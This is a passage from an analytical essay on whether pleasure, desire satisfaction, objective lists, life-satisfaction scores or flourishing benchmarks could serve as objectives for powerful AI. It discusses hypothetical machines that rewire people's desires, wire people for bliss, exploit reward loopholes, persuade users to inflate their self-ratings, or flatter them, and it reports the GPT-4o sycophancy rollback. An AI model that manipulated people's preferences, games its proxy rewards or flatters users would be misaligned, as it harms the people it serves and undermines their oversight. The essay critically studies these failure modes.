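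Desire theorists can avoid this by giving priority to desires about one's life as a whole, since most people would rather not be addicts. But an orphan brought up in a monastery may want to remain a monk only because he has no idea what cooks and gardeners do. Desire theorists can amend the theory again by asking what he would want if he were fully informed. This version still faces a case made famous by John Rawls, in which a brilliant mathematician knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns. Some desire theorists accept that this is the best life for her. Each amendment also gives the programmer more to specify, such as which desires are about a whole life and what full information includes.

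A powerful machine can raise the total by changing the world to suit people's desires or by changing the desires to suit the world. Muehlhauser and Helm expect the second to be easier, partly because people's preferences conflict. Suppose Ana and Ben both want the only house by the sea, each with a strength of 8. If the machine gives the house to one of them, it satisfies one desire and frustrates the other, so the total is 8 – 8, or 0. If it rewires them both to want only to lie on the ground, just as strongly, it can satisfy both and the total is 16. Another reason is that a single person's preferences can be incoherent. No outcome can fully satisfy someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, but a machine could replace those preferences with simpler ones.

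The natural reply is to count only the desires people have now. Almost everyone strongly desires not to be rewired, so the plan would score badly. In 2012 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed a machine that would work roughly this way. *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"* (Hibbard 2019) explains that it would build a model of each living person, show the models interactive pictures of possible futures, and have the models rate them.

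This seems right for rewiring, but it also applies to every other change in people's desires. A child who wants to be a firefighter may grow up to want to teach, and judging her future by her present desire would give the machine a reason to prevent that change. The designer has to distinguish growing up from manipulation, and desire theory alone doesn't say how. Hibbard himself calls it an interesting question how people today would value futures in which their values had changed.

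Muehlhauser and Helm recommend a more ambitious solution, in which the machine would satisfy the desires we would have if we were better informed, had replaced the desires we regret, and approved of how the new ones were formed. Yudkowsky had already proposed something similar for humanity as a whole, called "coherent extrapolated volition". Using these idealised desires would allow for moral progress and remove some contradictions. But Muehlhauser and Helm admit that nobody knows how to work them out, whose desires to start from, or how far they would converge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds a philosophical difficulty. If something benefits you because you would want it under ideal conditions, even though you don't want it now, the theory is really an objective list theory that uses hypothetical desires to discover what is on the list.

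### Desires in a world made of cells

Oesterheld (2015), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tried to write down the whole quantity, including who has desires in the first place. His world is a cellular automaton, a collection of cells whose states change together according to a fixed rule. Nothing in it comes labelled as a person. Oesterheld therefore considers every pattern of cells and asks what goal someone who chose that pattern might have had. He uses Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence:

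P(u | s) = P(s | u) × P(u) / P(s)

Here s is the pattern and u is a possible utility function, or goal. P(u) is how plausible that goal is before looking at the pattern, and it is higher for simpler goals. P(s | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser with that goal would pick the pattern. The pattern's welfare is the average of all the utility functions, weighted by P(u | s), and the quantity to maximise is the sum of this welfare over every pattern at every moment in history.

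Suppose a pattern moves towards a warm lamp, and its only possible goals are light, with a prior probability of 0.6, and warmth, with 0.4. Someone who wanted light would choose this pattern with probability 0.2, and someone who wanted warmth would choose it with probability 0.1. Multiplying each prior by the matching choice probability gives 0.12 and 0.04, so the pattern's goal is light with probability 0.75 and warmth with probability 0.25. If history turns out bright but cold, with a utility of 10 under the goal of light and 0 under the goal of warmth, the pattern's welfare is 7.5.

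Oesterheld acknowledges that the prior probabilities are subjective and that nobody can compute the full sum, even for a simulated world. He also accepts that simple patterns with trivial goals might dominate the sum. He leaves open how to scale each utility function, and the scaling affects how much that function counts in the total.

The formula doesn't prevent rewiring either, although it counts people's objections to it. A woman who lives for 80 years might at first assign 0.5 to a history in which she leads an ordinary life and 0 to one in which a machine rewires her at 30. After rewiring, she would assign 1 to the second history. If we count her preferences once a year, the ordinary life scores 80 × 0.5 = 40 and rewiring scores 30 × 0 + 50 × 1 = 50. Rewiring scores higher because the satisfied years outnumber the years in which she would have objected. The work is still useful because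 Oesterheld wrote the quantity down, which makes these weaknesses visible, and anyone who proposes to maximise desire satisfaction will have to make the same choices.

### Who writes the list?

An objective-list theorist can object to both the blissful vat and the rewired brain, since neither contains much knowledge, friendship or achievement. The simplest version of the quantity is

w = a₁g₁ + a₂g₂ + … + aₖgₖ

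where each g is the amount of one good in a person's life and each a is its weight.

Someone has to decide which goods go on the list. The psychologist Martin Seligman lists positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon included personal relations and success in one's rational aims, but doubted that any theory would ever explain how to compare them. Perfectionists, who follow Aristotle, derive the list from human nature, which shifts the disagreement to what human nature is. Others would list only staying alive. Aristotle thought that an account of the good life must leave nothing out, so one missing good is enough to refute a list. A machine that maximises the goods on a list will also give up any amount of a missing good, such as freedom, for a little more of a listed one, such as knowledge.

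The weights are just as difficult to set. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) considers someone who chooses a product by 24 criteria. She could not measure exactly how elegant or safe it is, or say whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or only one and a half times, and the criteria might not simply add up. People manage without exact weights because they can look at the result and reconsider, but an optimiser can turn a small error in the weights into a disaster. Suppose knowledge has a weight of 1.1 and friendship 1, and one unit of resources buys one unit of either. With 100 units to spend, an even split scores 105 and spending everything on knowledge scores 110. The machine would therefore provide knowledge and no friendship, because of a 10% difference in weight that nobody could justify.

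A designer can avoid this result by making each extra unit of a good count for less. If we take square roots of the amounts before weighting them, the even split scores 14.8 and knowledge alone scores 11. The designer must then choose how quickly extra units lose value, as well as which goods to list and how to weight them, and an error in any of these choices can lead the machine to the wrong action.

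Critics also call these theories élitist, since they imply that things can be good for people who neither want nor enjoy them. One reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, so someone can think that opera is good for everyone and still oppose forcing anyone to attend. This reply works for a philosopher or a government, but not for a machine that directly maximises the list, since it acts on whatever its objective ranks highest. Another reply is to put autonomy on the list. That helps, but enough of another good on the list, such as knowledge, can still outweigh it.

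The best reply is probably a hybrid theory, in which the listed goods benefit a person only if that person also wants or enjoys them. If we multiply the amount of each good by how much the person appreciates it, the miserable scholar and the contented body on the ground both score close to zero. Yudkowsky's view of scientific discovery has the same structure. The hybrid doesn't stop a machine from altering people to appreciate whichever listed good is easiest to supply, but it does rule out the worst outcomes on both sides, which no simple version of the three theories does.

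### Smiley faces

Many people's first reaction to these stories is that a machine clever enough to rebuild our brains could also see that we don't want it to. Hibbard and Yudkowsky argued about this for years.

In 2001 Hibbard proposed building simple machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what these machines had learned into more intelligent ones, as the source of their rewards. Yudkowsky replied in a book chapter, circulated in draft in 2006, by asking whether a network trained to recognise smiling faces would put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same category. If it did, a superintelligent machine that used the network for its rewards might cover the galaxy with microscopic smileys.

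In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of preferring "drama over reason". He wrote that the machine in Yudkowsky's story is intelligent enough to control the galaxy, yet unable to tell a smiley from a human face. He also complained that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework, with one particular kind of neural network.

Yudkowsky answered that being able to tell two things apart doesn't settle which of them counts. A machine may have an excellent model of the difference between a smiley and a person, while the part that issues rewards responds to both. No set of training photographs can settle what should be rewarded, because many categories fit the same photographs, and none of the photographs showed a smiley. He added that even if the network excluded every smiley and doll, the machine would still try to make as many smiling human faces as the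 available matter allowed.

Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, sides with Hibbard and generalises his argument. Any very intelligent machine, he argues, would have plenty of evidence that it makes mistakes: its concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to stop reasoning before it has considered everything. Programmers' protests that a plan is horrifying would be further evidence of a mistake. To carry on regardless, the machine would have to treat its conclusions as beyond question, which Loosemore calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He thinks the Golem Genie's literalness involves this assumption, and that it contradicts what the machine would know about itself. In his view, a machine with this flaw would notice it and redesign itself to take more context into account.

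Loosemore is right that an intelligent machine would doubt many of its conclusions. But a machine that maximises smiles could conclude, correctly and with great confidence, that its programmers meant something else, and it would change its plans only if its objective gave some weight to what they meant. He has a better point about Yudkowsky's suggestion that a machine built to satisfy its programmers might rewire them until they approve. A machine with a firm requirement to ask them before acting can't rewire them first. The danger comes from replacing that requirement with a quantity, such as the programmers' satisfaction, that the machine can raise in other ways.

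Current language models support part of Hibbard's case, since they have no difficulty in telling a drawing from a happy person. Heylighen goes further and argues that these models absorb human values along with human knowledge when they learn from text. He also agrees with Hibbard and Loosemore that counting smileys would hardly be a sign of intelligence. Yet he thinks badly specified criteria are a real problem, because systems trained by reinforcement learning do exploit loopholes in their rewards. Knowing what happiness is and receiving reward for it remain separate, and a designer has to connect them. (Rewarding a machine for people's answers to a questionnaire would replace the smile with another proxy.)

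A perfect detector of happiness would solve only the measurement problem. It would prevent a galaxy of smileys, which results from measuring happiness badly. But the Golem Genie's tiny minds really are happy, so if creating them is a mistake, the only mistake is hedonism.

### Do the theories agree in practice?

Utilitarians sometimes say that the choice between theories matters little in practice, because pleasure, satisfied desires and things like friendship usually go together. The table tests this with invented scores for three policies, first as a government might carry them out today, and then taken as far as a very powerful machine could take them.

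| Policy | Pleasure, today | Desires, today | List, today | Pleasure, extreme | Desires, extreme | List, extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat chronic pain | 8 | 8 | 7 | 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Give people what they ask for | 7 | 8 | 7 | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| Expand education | 7 | 7 | 8 | –20 | –10 | 100 |

At the extreme, a machine that treats pain would keep people in permanent bliss, doing nothing, one that gives people what they ask for would rewire them to ask for very little, and one that expands education would make people study even if they hate it.

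The utilitarians are right that the theories agree about the policies people have had to choose between so far. A government that follows the wrong theory when choosing among today's policies loses at most one point by the standards of the right one. At the extreme, however, the loss is always at least 80 points. Agreement about today's policies therefore doesn't support using any one of the theories as the objective of a machine that will have many more options.

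A designer might respond by keeping the machine weak or forbidding it to interfere with people's brains. Both would help, but they would limit how far the machine maximises its objective without improving the objective itself.

### Weighting the theories by their probability

Perhaps the designer doesn't have to choose a theory. Utilitarians already weigh uncertain outcomes by their probability, and a machine could do the same with theories of well-being. If p is the probability that a theory is true and v is the value of an outcome according to that theory, the machine would maximise

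V = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃

Suppose the designer gives hedonism a probability of 50%, desire theory 30% and objective-list theory 20%. Besides the three extremes in the table, the machine can now provide good lives of a more familiar kind, which score 60 on every theory.

| Option | Calculation | V |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent bliss | 0.5 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 | 53 |
| Rewired desires | 0.5 × 20 + 0.3 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 | 40 |
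| Compulsory study | 0.5 × (–20) + 0.3 × (–10) + 0.2 × 100 | 7 |
| Good lives | 0.5 × 60 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 60 | 60 |

Weighting the three theories ranks the good lives first, although each theory alone would have ranked a different extreme first. This is an advantage of weighting, because an outcome that is excellent on one theory and worthless on the others can rank first only if its excellence outweighs a large penalty.

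However, a small change in the probabilities reverses the result. If they are 60%, 25% and 15%, permanent bliss scores 62.5 and beats the good lives. Few philosophers would claim to know whether hedonism is 50% or 60% likely, yet in this example the machine's choice of future for everyone depends on that difference.

The result also depends on the scale. The calculation treats a point of pleasure as equal to a point of satisfied desire, and nothing in either theory justifies that. Doubling all the pleasure scores doesn't change how hedonism ranks any two outcomes or gambles, but with the original probabilities, permanent bliss then scores 103 and the good lives score 90. Harsanyi's theorem left the same difficulty with Ana's and Carla's utilities, but here it arises between theories, and no person's choices could help to settle it.

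Worse, a theory whose scores have no upper limit can dominate the calculation. If the machine finds a form of bliss that scores 10,000 under hedonism, a probability of just 1% for hedonism gives that option 100 points, which is more than the good lives can score. One remedy is to give every theory the same range. Hibbard's 2012 design did this with people's utilities, restricting each person's values to between 0 and 1. Doing the same with theories would mean dividing all the pleasure scores by 10,000 and the other scores by 100. At the original probabilities, bliss would then score 0.53. The good lives would score only about 0.30, because their pleasure would count as 0.006 instead of 0.6, and bliss would still win. The cap stops hedonism from outweighing the other theories, but it also makes ordinary pleasure count for almost nothing once the machine has discovered something stronger.

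### A machine that learns what people want

Stuart Russell would have the machine learn what it should maximise instead of relying on its designer's guesses. Hibbard quotes the three principles from Russell's book *Human Compatible*. Under these principles, the machine's only objective is to maximise the realisation of human preferences, it is initially uncertain what those preferences are, and the ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour.

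Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, explains how this could work as an "assistance game" between a person and a robot. The robot can't see the person's preferences, so it starts with a probability for each set she might have and revises these probabilities as she makes choices, gives orders and complains. Its goal is always to satisfy her actual preferences. Russell defines behaviour broadly, to include requests, inaction and even social institutions.

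One attraction is that such a robot has a reason to let people stop it. Suppose it estimates that a plan has an 80% chance of being worth 10 to Carla and a 20% chance of being worth –20. Going ahead has an expected value of 8 – 4, or 4. If the robot asks Carla first, and she knows what she wants, she will approve the plan if it is good and veto it if it is bad, so asking has an expected value of 8. This advantage depends on her judgement. If she vetoed every bad plan but also half the good ones, asking would have an expected value of only 4, the same as going ahead.

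Russell's proposal is a clear improvement on giving a machine a fixed theory of well-being, because his robot treats its programmers' objections as information about its objective, which the machine that pursued smiles did not. But his proposal still faces three difficulties that affected the earlier ones.

A robot that learns people's preferences has to start by assigning a probability to each possible preference. If that probability is zero, no evidence can raise it, because Bayes' theorem multiplies by it. Russell therefore advises giving every logically possible preference some probability, however small. This prevents the worst error, but the designer still has to decide how to divide the rest of the probability, and two robots with different starting probabilities can draw different conclusions from the same behaviour.

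Behaviour is also a poor guide to preferences. Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move. A machine that assumed she was perfectly rational would conclude that she wanted to lose, so the machine needs a model of how people make mistakes. People can also be wrong about their reasons. Muehlhauser and Helm describe an experiment in which men chose the more attractive of two photographs and then explained their choice. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs. Most of the men didn't notice, and explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. Muehlhauser and Helm hope that neuroscience can help, since the brain seems to have one system for habits and another for pursuing goals, and the second may contain a person's true values. But a brain scan can't show that the second system is the one that ought to count, because that is a judgement about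 what is good for people.

Preferences also change, and the robot can influence how. Russell asks whether it should serve a person's preferences in 2022, her preferences in 2035, or some average of the two. He warns that a machine could gradually mould people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. This is a slower form of the rewiring problem, and people may not notice it in time to object.

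The deepest difficulty is that Russell's first principle already assumes a theory of well-being. His machine is uncertain about which preferences people have, but not about whether satisfying them is what makes people's lives go well. Some alignment researchers think that preferences are the wrong target. We could make the machine uncertain about the theory too, with initial probabilities of 50% for hedonism, 30% for desire theory and 20% for objective-list theory, and let it update these by observing people. Suppose it sees someone refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. Desire theorists expect this because she wants a real life, objective-list theorists because she sees the value of one, and hedonists because people have a useful but false belief that reality matters. If her refusal is 90% likely under each theory, then by Bayes' theorem the machine's probabilities stay the same, however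 many such refusals it observes.

A defender could answer that people also argue about well-being, and that the machine should treat their considered judgements as evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that every theory of well-being ultimately rests on such judgements. This is reasonable, but to weigh that evidence the machine would need to know how likely people are to judge correctly if each theory is true. A hedonist will say that people tend to be wrong about the cases in dispute. The designer has to supply these probabilities, which will largely determine the machine's conclusion.

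Russell notes that when uncertainty about an objective can't be resolved, we can average over the possibilities and get an equivalent problem with one definite objective. A machine that can't learn which theory is true will therefore maximise V with whatever probabilities and scales its designer chose, just as the weighted machine did. It also loses its reason to ask Carla. If the aim is to satisfy her preferences, her veto is informative because she is a good source on what she wants. But if the question is whether she would be better off in permanent bliss that she doesn't want, the machine already expects her to say no, so it learns nothing from her veto.

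## Is well-being too subjective to be a target?

A critic could set aside the choice between theories and object that well-being, on any of them, is the wrong sort of thing for a machine to pursue. The usual argument is short:

1. Well-being is subjective.
2. Nothing subjective can be a machine's target.
3. So well-being can't be a machine's target.

The conclusion follows only if "subjective" means the same in both premises, and people use the word in at least four ways. They may mean that:

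- well-being consists in mental states, such as pleasure and pain;
- it depends on a person's own attitudes, such as what she wants or approves of;
- we know about it mainly from what people tell us;
- there is no fact about what is good for anyone.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises are about different things when each is read in the way that makes it easy to accept. The first is easy to accept because pain is a feeling, and the second because no machine could track a fact that doesn't exist.

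### Feelings and tastes

Carla's toothache exists only in her mind, but it is still a fact that she has one, and her dentist would be mistaken if he denied it. An anaesthetist tries to make sure that a patient feels nothing, watches her pulse and breathing for signs of pain, and can succeed or fail. A machine could have the same target. Pain is harder to detect than a broken tooth, but that only makes it harder to tell whether the target has been met.

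Attitudes are no greater obstacle. If Ana loves olives and Ben hates them, there may be no answer to whether olives improve a meal, but a machine that cooks for both of them can still get dinner right by putting olives only on Ana's plate. What suits people varies, as shoe sizes do, and a shop can still aim to sell everyone shoes that fit. (The machine might change Ben's tastes instead, but that doesn't show that he has none.)

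In *Can I Get A Little Less Satisfaction, Please?*, Plant (2020) points out that a theory can make well-being depend on mental states without leaving it up to the person. He considers a struggling artist who would be happier as an accountant but firmly believes that her life would be worse. If hedonism is true, she is wrong. If desire theory is true, people can also be wrong about how well they are doing, since a desire can be satisfied without their finding out. On either theory, there is a fact about how well a person is doing, and a machine could be right or wrong about it.

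### If there are no facts about what is good

Some philosophers accept that Ana feels pleasure but deny there is any fact about whether pleasure is good for her. On their view, calling it good expresses an attitude, or states something false.

Even this doesn't make the second premise true as stated. Programmers gave chess programs the target of winning without needing it to be a fact that winning at chess is good. A designer who accepts this view can still build a machine to increase people's pleasure, but she can't claim to have discovered the correct objective, only that this is what she and others want the machine to do.

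A critic who rejects well-being because there are no facts about value can't then recommend another objective, such as survival, knowledge or biodiversity, as what really matters. Whether a population is still alive next year is an objective fact, but whether its survival is good is a question about value, and on her view such questions have no true answers. She might reply that we can count the living but can't count happiness. That is a separate objection about measurement. Or she might reply that almost everyone wants to survive, but then she is relying on people's attitudes.

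G. E. Moore did raise an objection specifically to well-being in 1903. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Moore believed in facts about what is good but thought the phrase "good for me" added nothing to them. If I call pleasure good for me, he argued, I can only mean that the pleasure is good or that my having it is good. The entry replies that Moore assumes what he needs to prove, that plain "good" is enough for every judgement of value we might want to make. But a designer could accept Moore's view and still have the machine add up everyone's pleasure, maximising the same sum under another description. Moore's argument would also apply to the claim that survival is good for the survivor.

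### Life satisfaction

The remaining claim is that we know about well-being mainly from what people tell us. The second premise here is the empirical claim that these reports are too poor for a machine to use. Economists believed something like this for decades. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *The comparability of subjective scales*, they effectively gave up on measuring feelings until interest returned in the 1970s.

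The most common measure today is a single question: "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life, nowadays?" People answer on a scale from 0 (not at all satisfied) to 10 (completely satisfied). Plant reports that this usually takes 30 seconds or less. A more detailed method, in which people divide the previous day into episodes and score how each one felt, takes about 40 minutes.

Some analysts already add up the answers, counting one extra point of life satisfaction for one person for one year as one "WELLBY". A programme that raises 1,000 people from 6 to 7 for two years is worth 2,000 WELLBYs. The sum of WELLBYs is very close to W, the utilitarian's total, if life satisfaction is the same thing as well-being.

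Plant argues that life satisfaction is not the same as well-being. People who equate the two usually think each person is the authority on how well her own life goes. Plant thinks their view is a form of desire theory that counts only desires about one's life as a whole. If Ben has two such desires, to run a marathon and to fall in love, and cares about them equally, his life satisfaction is the average of how far he has fulfilled each.

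Plant's main objection is that if people's own judgement settles how well their lives are going, they could make their lives perfect just by judging that they are. A defender of the theory can require the judgement to be well informed and free from manipulation. But someone might know all the facts, be under no one's influence, and still call their life perfect because two is a prime number. Ruling out silly reasons would take away people's authority over how well their lives are going, which was the point of the theory.

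A defender could answer that people can't change their sincere judgements at will. Ben can say "10" whenever he likes, but he can't decide to believe it, any more than he can decide to believe that it is raining. This is a reasonable reply for one person acting alone, but it is much weaker when a machine is trying to raise the score, because persuasion can change people's sincere judgements. Plant observes that anyone who holds the theory should welcome a campaign to encourage people to rate their present lives as highly as possible. A chatbot that talks to millions of people every day would be well placed to run one.

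Plant also objects that the theory leaves out too many creatures. A dog can be in agony, but it presumably has no view of its life as a whole. If well-being is a judgement about one's life, setting the dog on fire doesn't make it worse off. Its well-being is undefined rather than zero, so a machine that added up life satisfaction would have no number to enter for it. Plant also objects to counting happiness for animals and life satisfaction for humans, because somewhere in our evolutionary past a child would then have had a different kind of well-being from its almost identical parents.

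These arguments are convincing against life satisfaction as a theory of well-being but, as Plant says, they don't show that the surveys are useless. People rate their lives by their own standards, and most theories broadly agree about which lives are going well, so the ratings probably contain information about well-being whichever theory is true. Life satisfaction is therefore a proxy for well-being. A doctor relies on a similar proxy when she asks a patient where it hurts.

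### Stretching the scale

To add or average the answers, we also have to assume that the steps between them are equal. Suppose everyone in group A answers 6, while half of group B answers 4 and the other half 9. B's average is 6.5, so B seems to be better off. But going from 4 to 6 may add 2 units of satisfaction while going from 6 to 9 adds only 1.5, so that a 9 should count as 7.5. B's average is then 5.75, which puts A ahead, even though nobody has changed an answer and a higher answer still always means more satisfaction.

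The ranking can change because B has more people at both ends. Everyone in A is above 5 but nobody is above 8, while half of B is at 4 and the other half is above 8. If the dissatisfied half of B had answered 6 instead of 4, B would be ahead however much we stretched the scale.

Bond and Lang (2019) argued in *The Sad Truth About Happiness Scales* that cases like A and B are normal. Each answer covers a range of underlying happiness, and when researchers estimate the distribution of happiness in two groups from large samples, neither group is ahead at every level. Some stretching of the scale will therefore almost always reverse the ranking. Their examples include whether men have become happier relative to women, and whether people become happier as national income grows. The answers depend on whether happiness follows a symmetrical bell curve or one with a long tail of very happy people.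 None of the nine prominent areas of happiness research they examined met the conditions for ranking groups without assuming a shape for the distribution.

Some economists reply that we can compare medians instead of averages, since the person in the middle stays in the middle however we stretch the scale. This helps with some questions, but not with maximising total well-being, because the total depends on how much everyone has. Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, showed that relabelling the answers can reverse a result only if the cause being studied has different effects at different levels of happiness. If a policy makes more people answer above 3, more answer above 4, and so on all the way up, no relabelling can make it look harmful.

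The most informative reply is to examine how much people actually distort the scale. In *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, Kaiser and Lepinteur (2025) score every possible distortion by dividing the standard deviation of the steps between answers by the largest standard deviation those steps could have. A scale with equal steps scores 0, and one on which a single step covers the whole range scores 1.

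The same method can score the example above. Suppose answers of 7, 8 and 9 are really worth 6.5, 7 and 7.5, and the other answers keep their values. The ten steps are then six of 1, three of 0.5 and one of 2.5. Their standard deviation is about 0.55 and the largest possible is 3, so the score is about 0.18. A milder distortion, spread over more of the scale and scoring about 0.05, would be enough to make A and B equal.

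To find out how people use the scale, Kaiser and Lepinteur asked 1,127 adults in Britain and the United States to rate their lives from 0 to 10. Each person then moved sliders along a line to show how far apart the possible answers had seemed. The sliders started in random positions to avoid suggesting equal steps. Among the 883 people who passed attention and comprehension checks, the average score was 0.174, after corrections for low effort and for people who had meant the steps to be equal. Other methods gave similar results. In one, people rated their height from 0 to 10 and then gave their actual height, which shows how they turn a quantity into a rating, though they might rate their lives differently.

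Kaiser and Lepinteur rightly call this departure from equal steps mild, but it is about as large as the distortion that put A ahead of B. Their score measures only the size of a distortion, so we can't tell from it whether people's actual distortions would favour A or B. Close comparisons between groups with different spreads therefore remain doubtful.

Kaiser and Lepinteur also recalculated the results of 73 papers on well-being from leading economics journals. About 25% of the results could be reversed by a distortion of plausible size, and about 60% if any distortion was allowed. But among results that had less than a one in a thousand chance of arising without a real effect, about 95% stayed statistically significant under any distortion. Answers to questions about well-being also predict behaviour. Kaiser and Lepinteur cite earlier work in which people who reported less satisfaction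 with their jobs or housing were more likely to leave them later, and the relationship was close to a straight line.

So self-reports often tell us whether something makes people better or worse off. They are much less reliable about how much. Kaiser and Lepinteur found that the signs of the effects of income and unemployment were fairly robust, but that the size of one relative to the other could vary substantially. Suppose losing a job costs someone 1 point and an extra £10,000 a year adds 0.2. She then needs £50,000 to make up for the job. If a plausible stretching changes the figures to 1.2 and 0.15, she needs £80,000. A government that only wants to know whether unemployment is bad can ignore the difference. A machine that maximises a total can't, because it has to decide how much employment to give up for how much income. (It also has to know whether Ana's 6 and Ben's 6 stand for the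 same level of satisfaction, which is a separate problem.)

### Scoring AI systems on flourishing

Some researchers have begun to score AI systems on something closer to well-being than to accuracy. In *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025) used the Flourishing AI Benchmark to test 28 language models on seven dimensions: character, close relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Most of the 1,229 questions have a correct answer, and many come from existing exams in subjects such as anatomy and philosophy. The rest ask for advice, and other language models acting as experts on each dimension judge the replies.

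Each dimension has three scores: one for factual questions, one for advice on that dimension, and one for how well the advice on other dimensions serves it where the judges think it is relevant. The benchmark combines them with a geometric mean, which multiplies n scores and takes the nth root. OpenAI's o3, the best model tested, scored 74, 43 and 25 on faith, which gives

(74 × 43 × 25)^(1/3) ≈ 43

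The overall score is the geometric mean of the scores on the seven dimensions, and o3 scored 72 out of 100. Hilliard and colleagues set 90 as the threshold for strong alignment, though they admit that it is somewhat arbitrary.

The geometric mean is a good answer to one problem with objective lists, because a machine that provided a great deal of knowledge but no friendship would score zero if both were on the list. But someone still has to choose what goes on the list. Six of the dimensions come from the work of Tyler VanderWeele, who directs Harvard's Human Flourishing Program. He regarded religious community as a route to flourishing rather than a component of it, but Hilliard and colleagues added faith as a seventh. Without that dimension, o3 would have scored about 78.

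A larger limitation is that the benchmark scores a model's answers rather than their effect on people's lives. A model can know a lot of anatomy and give advice that the judges admire without making anyone healthier. The benchmark is useful for spotting a model that gives bad advice about money or friendship, but training a machine to maximise the score would teach it to please the judges.

In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want developers to go beyond preventing harm and build systems that actively support flourishing. They compare present work on AI safety to psychology when it studied mostly illness. They point out that a model can refuse every dangerous request and still flatter its users or waste their time. But they also warn against paternalism and against systems that "treat well-being as a single objective to maximize". They want users and communities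 to decide what flourishing means for themselves. For example, a person might authorise an assistant to hold her to her long-term plans, but the developer shouldn't choose those plans for her.

This is a sensible way to treat attitudes that differ from person to person, and it lets flourishing guide a system's design without becoming one number for the system to increase. The proposal is harder to apply when what a user asks for today conflicts with what she would endorse next month, because the designer then has to decide which counts as her own choice.

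Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, come closer to proposing an objective. They define Return on Flourishing as

RoF = ΔF / C

where ΔF is the change in flourishing that a project causes and C is the cost of the resources it uses. Flourishing, F, is a weighted sum over physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and "planetary" well-being. Surveys are too slow and expensive for most companies, so Ruan and colleagues would combine them with indicators such as health records and sickness absence. They note that such indicators can be ambiguous, since more people may use a support service because they are struggling or because it has become easier to reach.

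Ruan and colleagues illustrate the measure with an imaginary company that introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. An ordinary business case would count this as a success. Ruan and colleagues would have the company redesign the jobs, because they require more than a positive total. No important dimension may fall below an agreed threshold, no group may suffer an unacceptable loss, and the result must hold under other reasonable weights.

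For similar reasons they say that RoF is not a "ready-made universal reward function". Nobody has calibrated the weights or tested the framework in a field trial, and they want the public to have a say in what it measures. A machine that maximised the formula alone could also trade away a right or a whole dimension for a higher total. Yet in the same paper they propose giving AI systems the objective

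R = αΠ + βF

where Π is profit or output, and they expect the weight on flourishing, β, to approach 1 as advanced AI makes goods abundant. This equation has none of the safeguards in it. Unless a designer adds them as separate constraints, it allows the trade-offs that Ruan and colleagues rule out elsewhere.

Another problem with RoF as an objective is that it is a ratio. A project that adds 10 units of flourishing at a cost of 1 has a return of 10, while one that adds 1,000 units at a cost of 200 has a return of only 5. A machine that maximised the return would choose the first project even if it had a budget of 200 and couldn't repeat the first. The ratio is fine for ranking investments, but maximising it isn't the same as making people's lives go as well as possible.

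### Approval today and satisfaction later

Developers already train models on one kind of self-report, which is whether people like an answer. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after users complained that it flattered them and agreed with almost anything. OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and it thought a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check. This was one incident, and several things changed at once, but it fits the worry about proxies because people approved of individual answers and many of them disliked the model that resulted.

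In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested how such a model affects people over time. They assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations with it over three weeks, on personal matters such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three chatbots used the same underlying model. The sycophantic one had instructions to support the user's views, and the neutral one gave several perspectives without taking sides.

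People felt better after talking to the sycophantic chatbot than to the neutral one, found it more helpful, and felt that it understood them better. But over the three weeks, they reported less satisfaction with their real-life social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 versus 5.70 out of 7). The two groups spent about as much time with other people, and their general mood was no different.

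A developer could draw three different conclusions from these results, depending on which measure is used as the reward. If the reward is how people feel just after a conversation, training will favour the sycophantic chatbot. If it is their satisfaction with friends and family, training will favour the neutral one. If it is their mood over the three weeks, training will favour neither. All three measures are self-reports, and each is natural to ask about if you want to improve someone's well-being.

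The difference in social satisfaction is small, and Ibrahim and colleagues preregistered it only as an exploratory measure. They also chose topics on which agreement was likely to do harm, and they instructed the chatbot to flatter, so the experiment doesn't show that training on approval causes flattery. It is also unclear whether anyone's life got worse. The researchers suggest that effortless understanding from a chatbot raises the standard by which people judge their friends. If so, the friendships may be as good as before, even though people rate them lower. Someone who equates well-being with satisfaction will count that as a loss, but a hedonist will see none so far, because mood didn't change. The experiment is still good evidence that the answers people give straight after a conversation are a poor guide to those they give later about the rest of their lives.

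Letting users choose may not solve this. In a separate study, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot without being told which was which, and 54.6% most wanted to keep talking to the sycophantic one. Participants were more likely to say it understood them best, but not that it gave the most useful advice. Laukkonen and colleagues could fairly reply that picking a chatbot after three exchanges differs from deciding what kind of life to lead, but most people choose their software in about that way.

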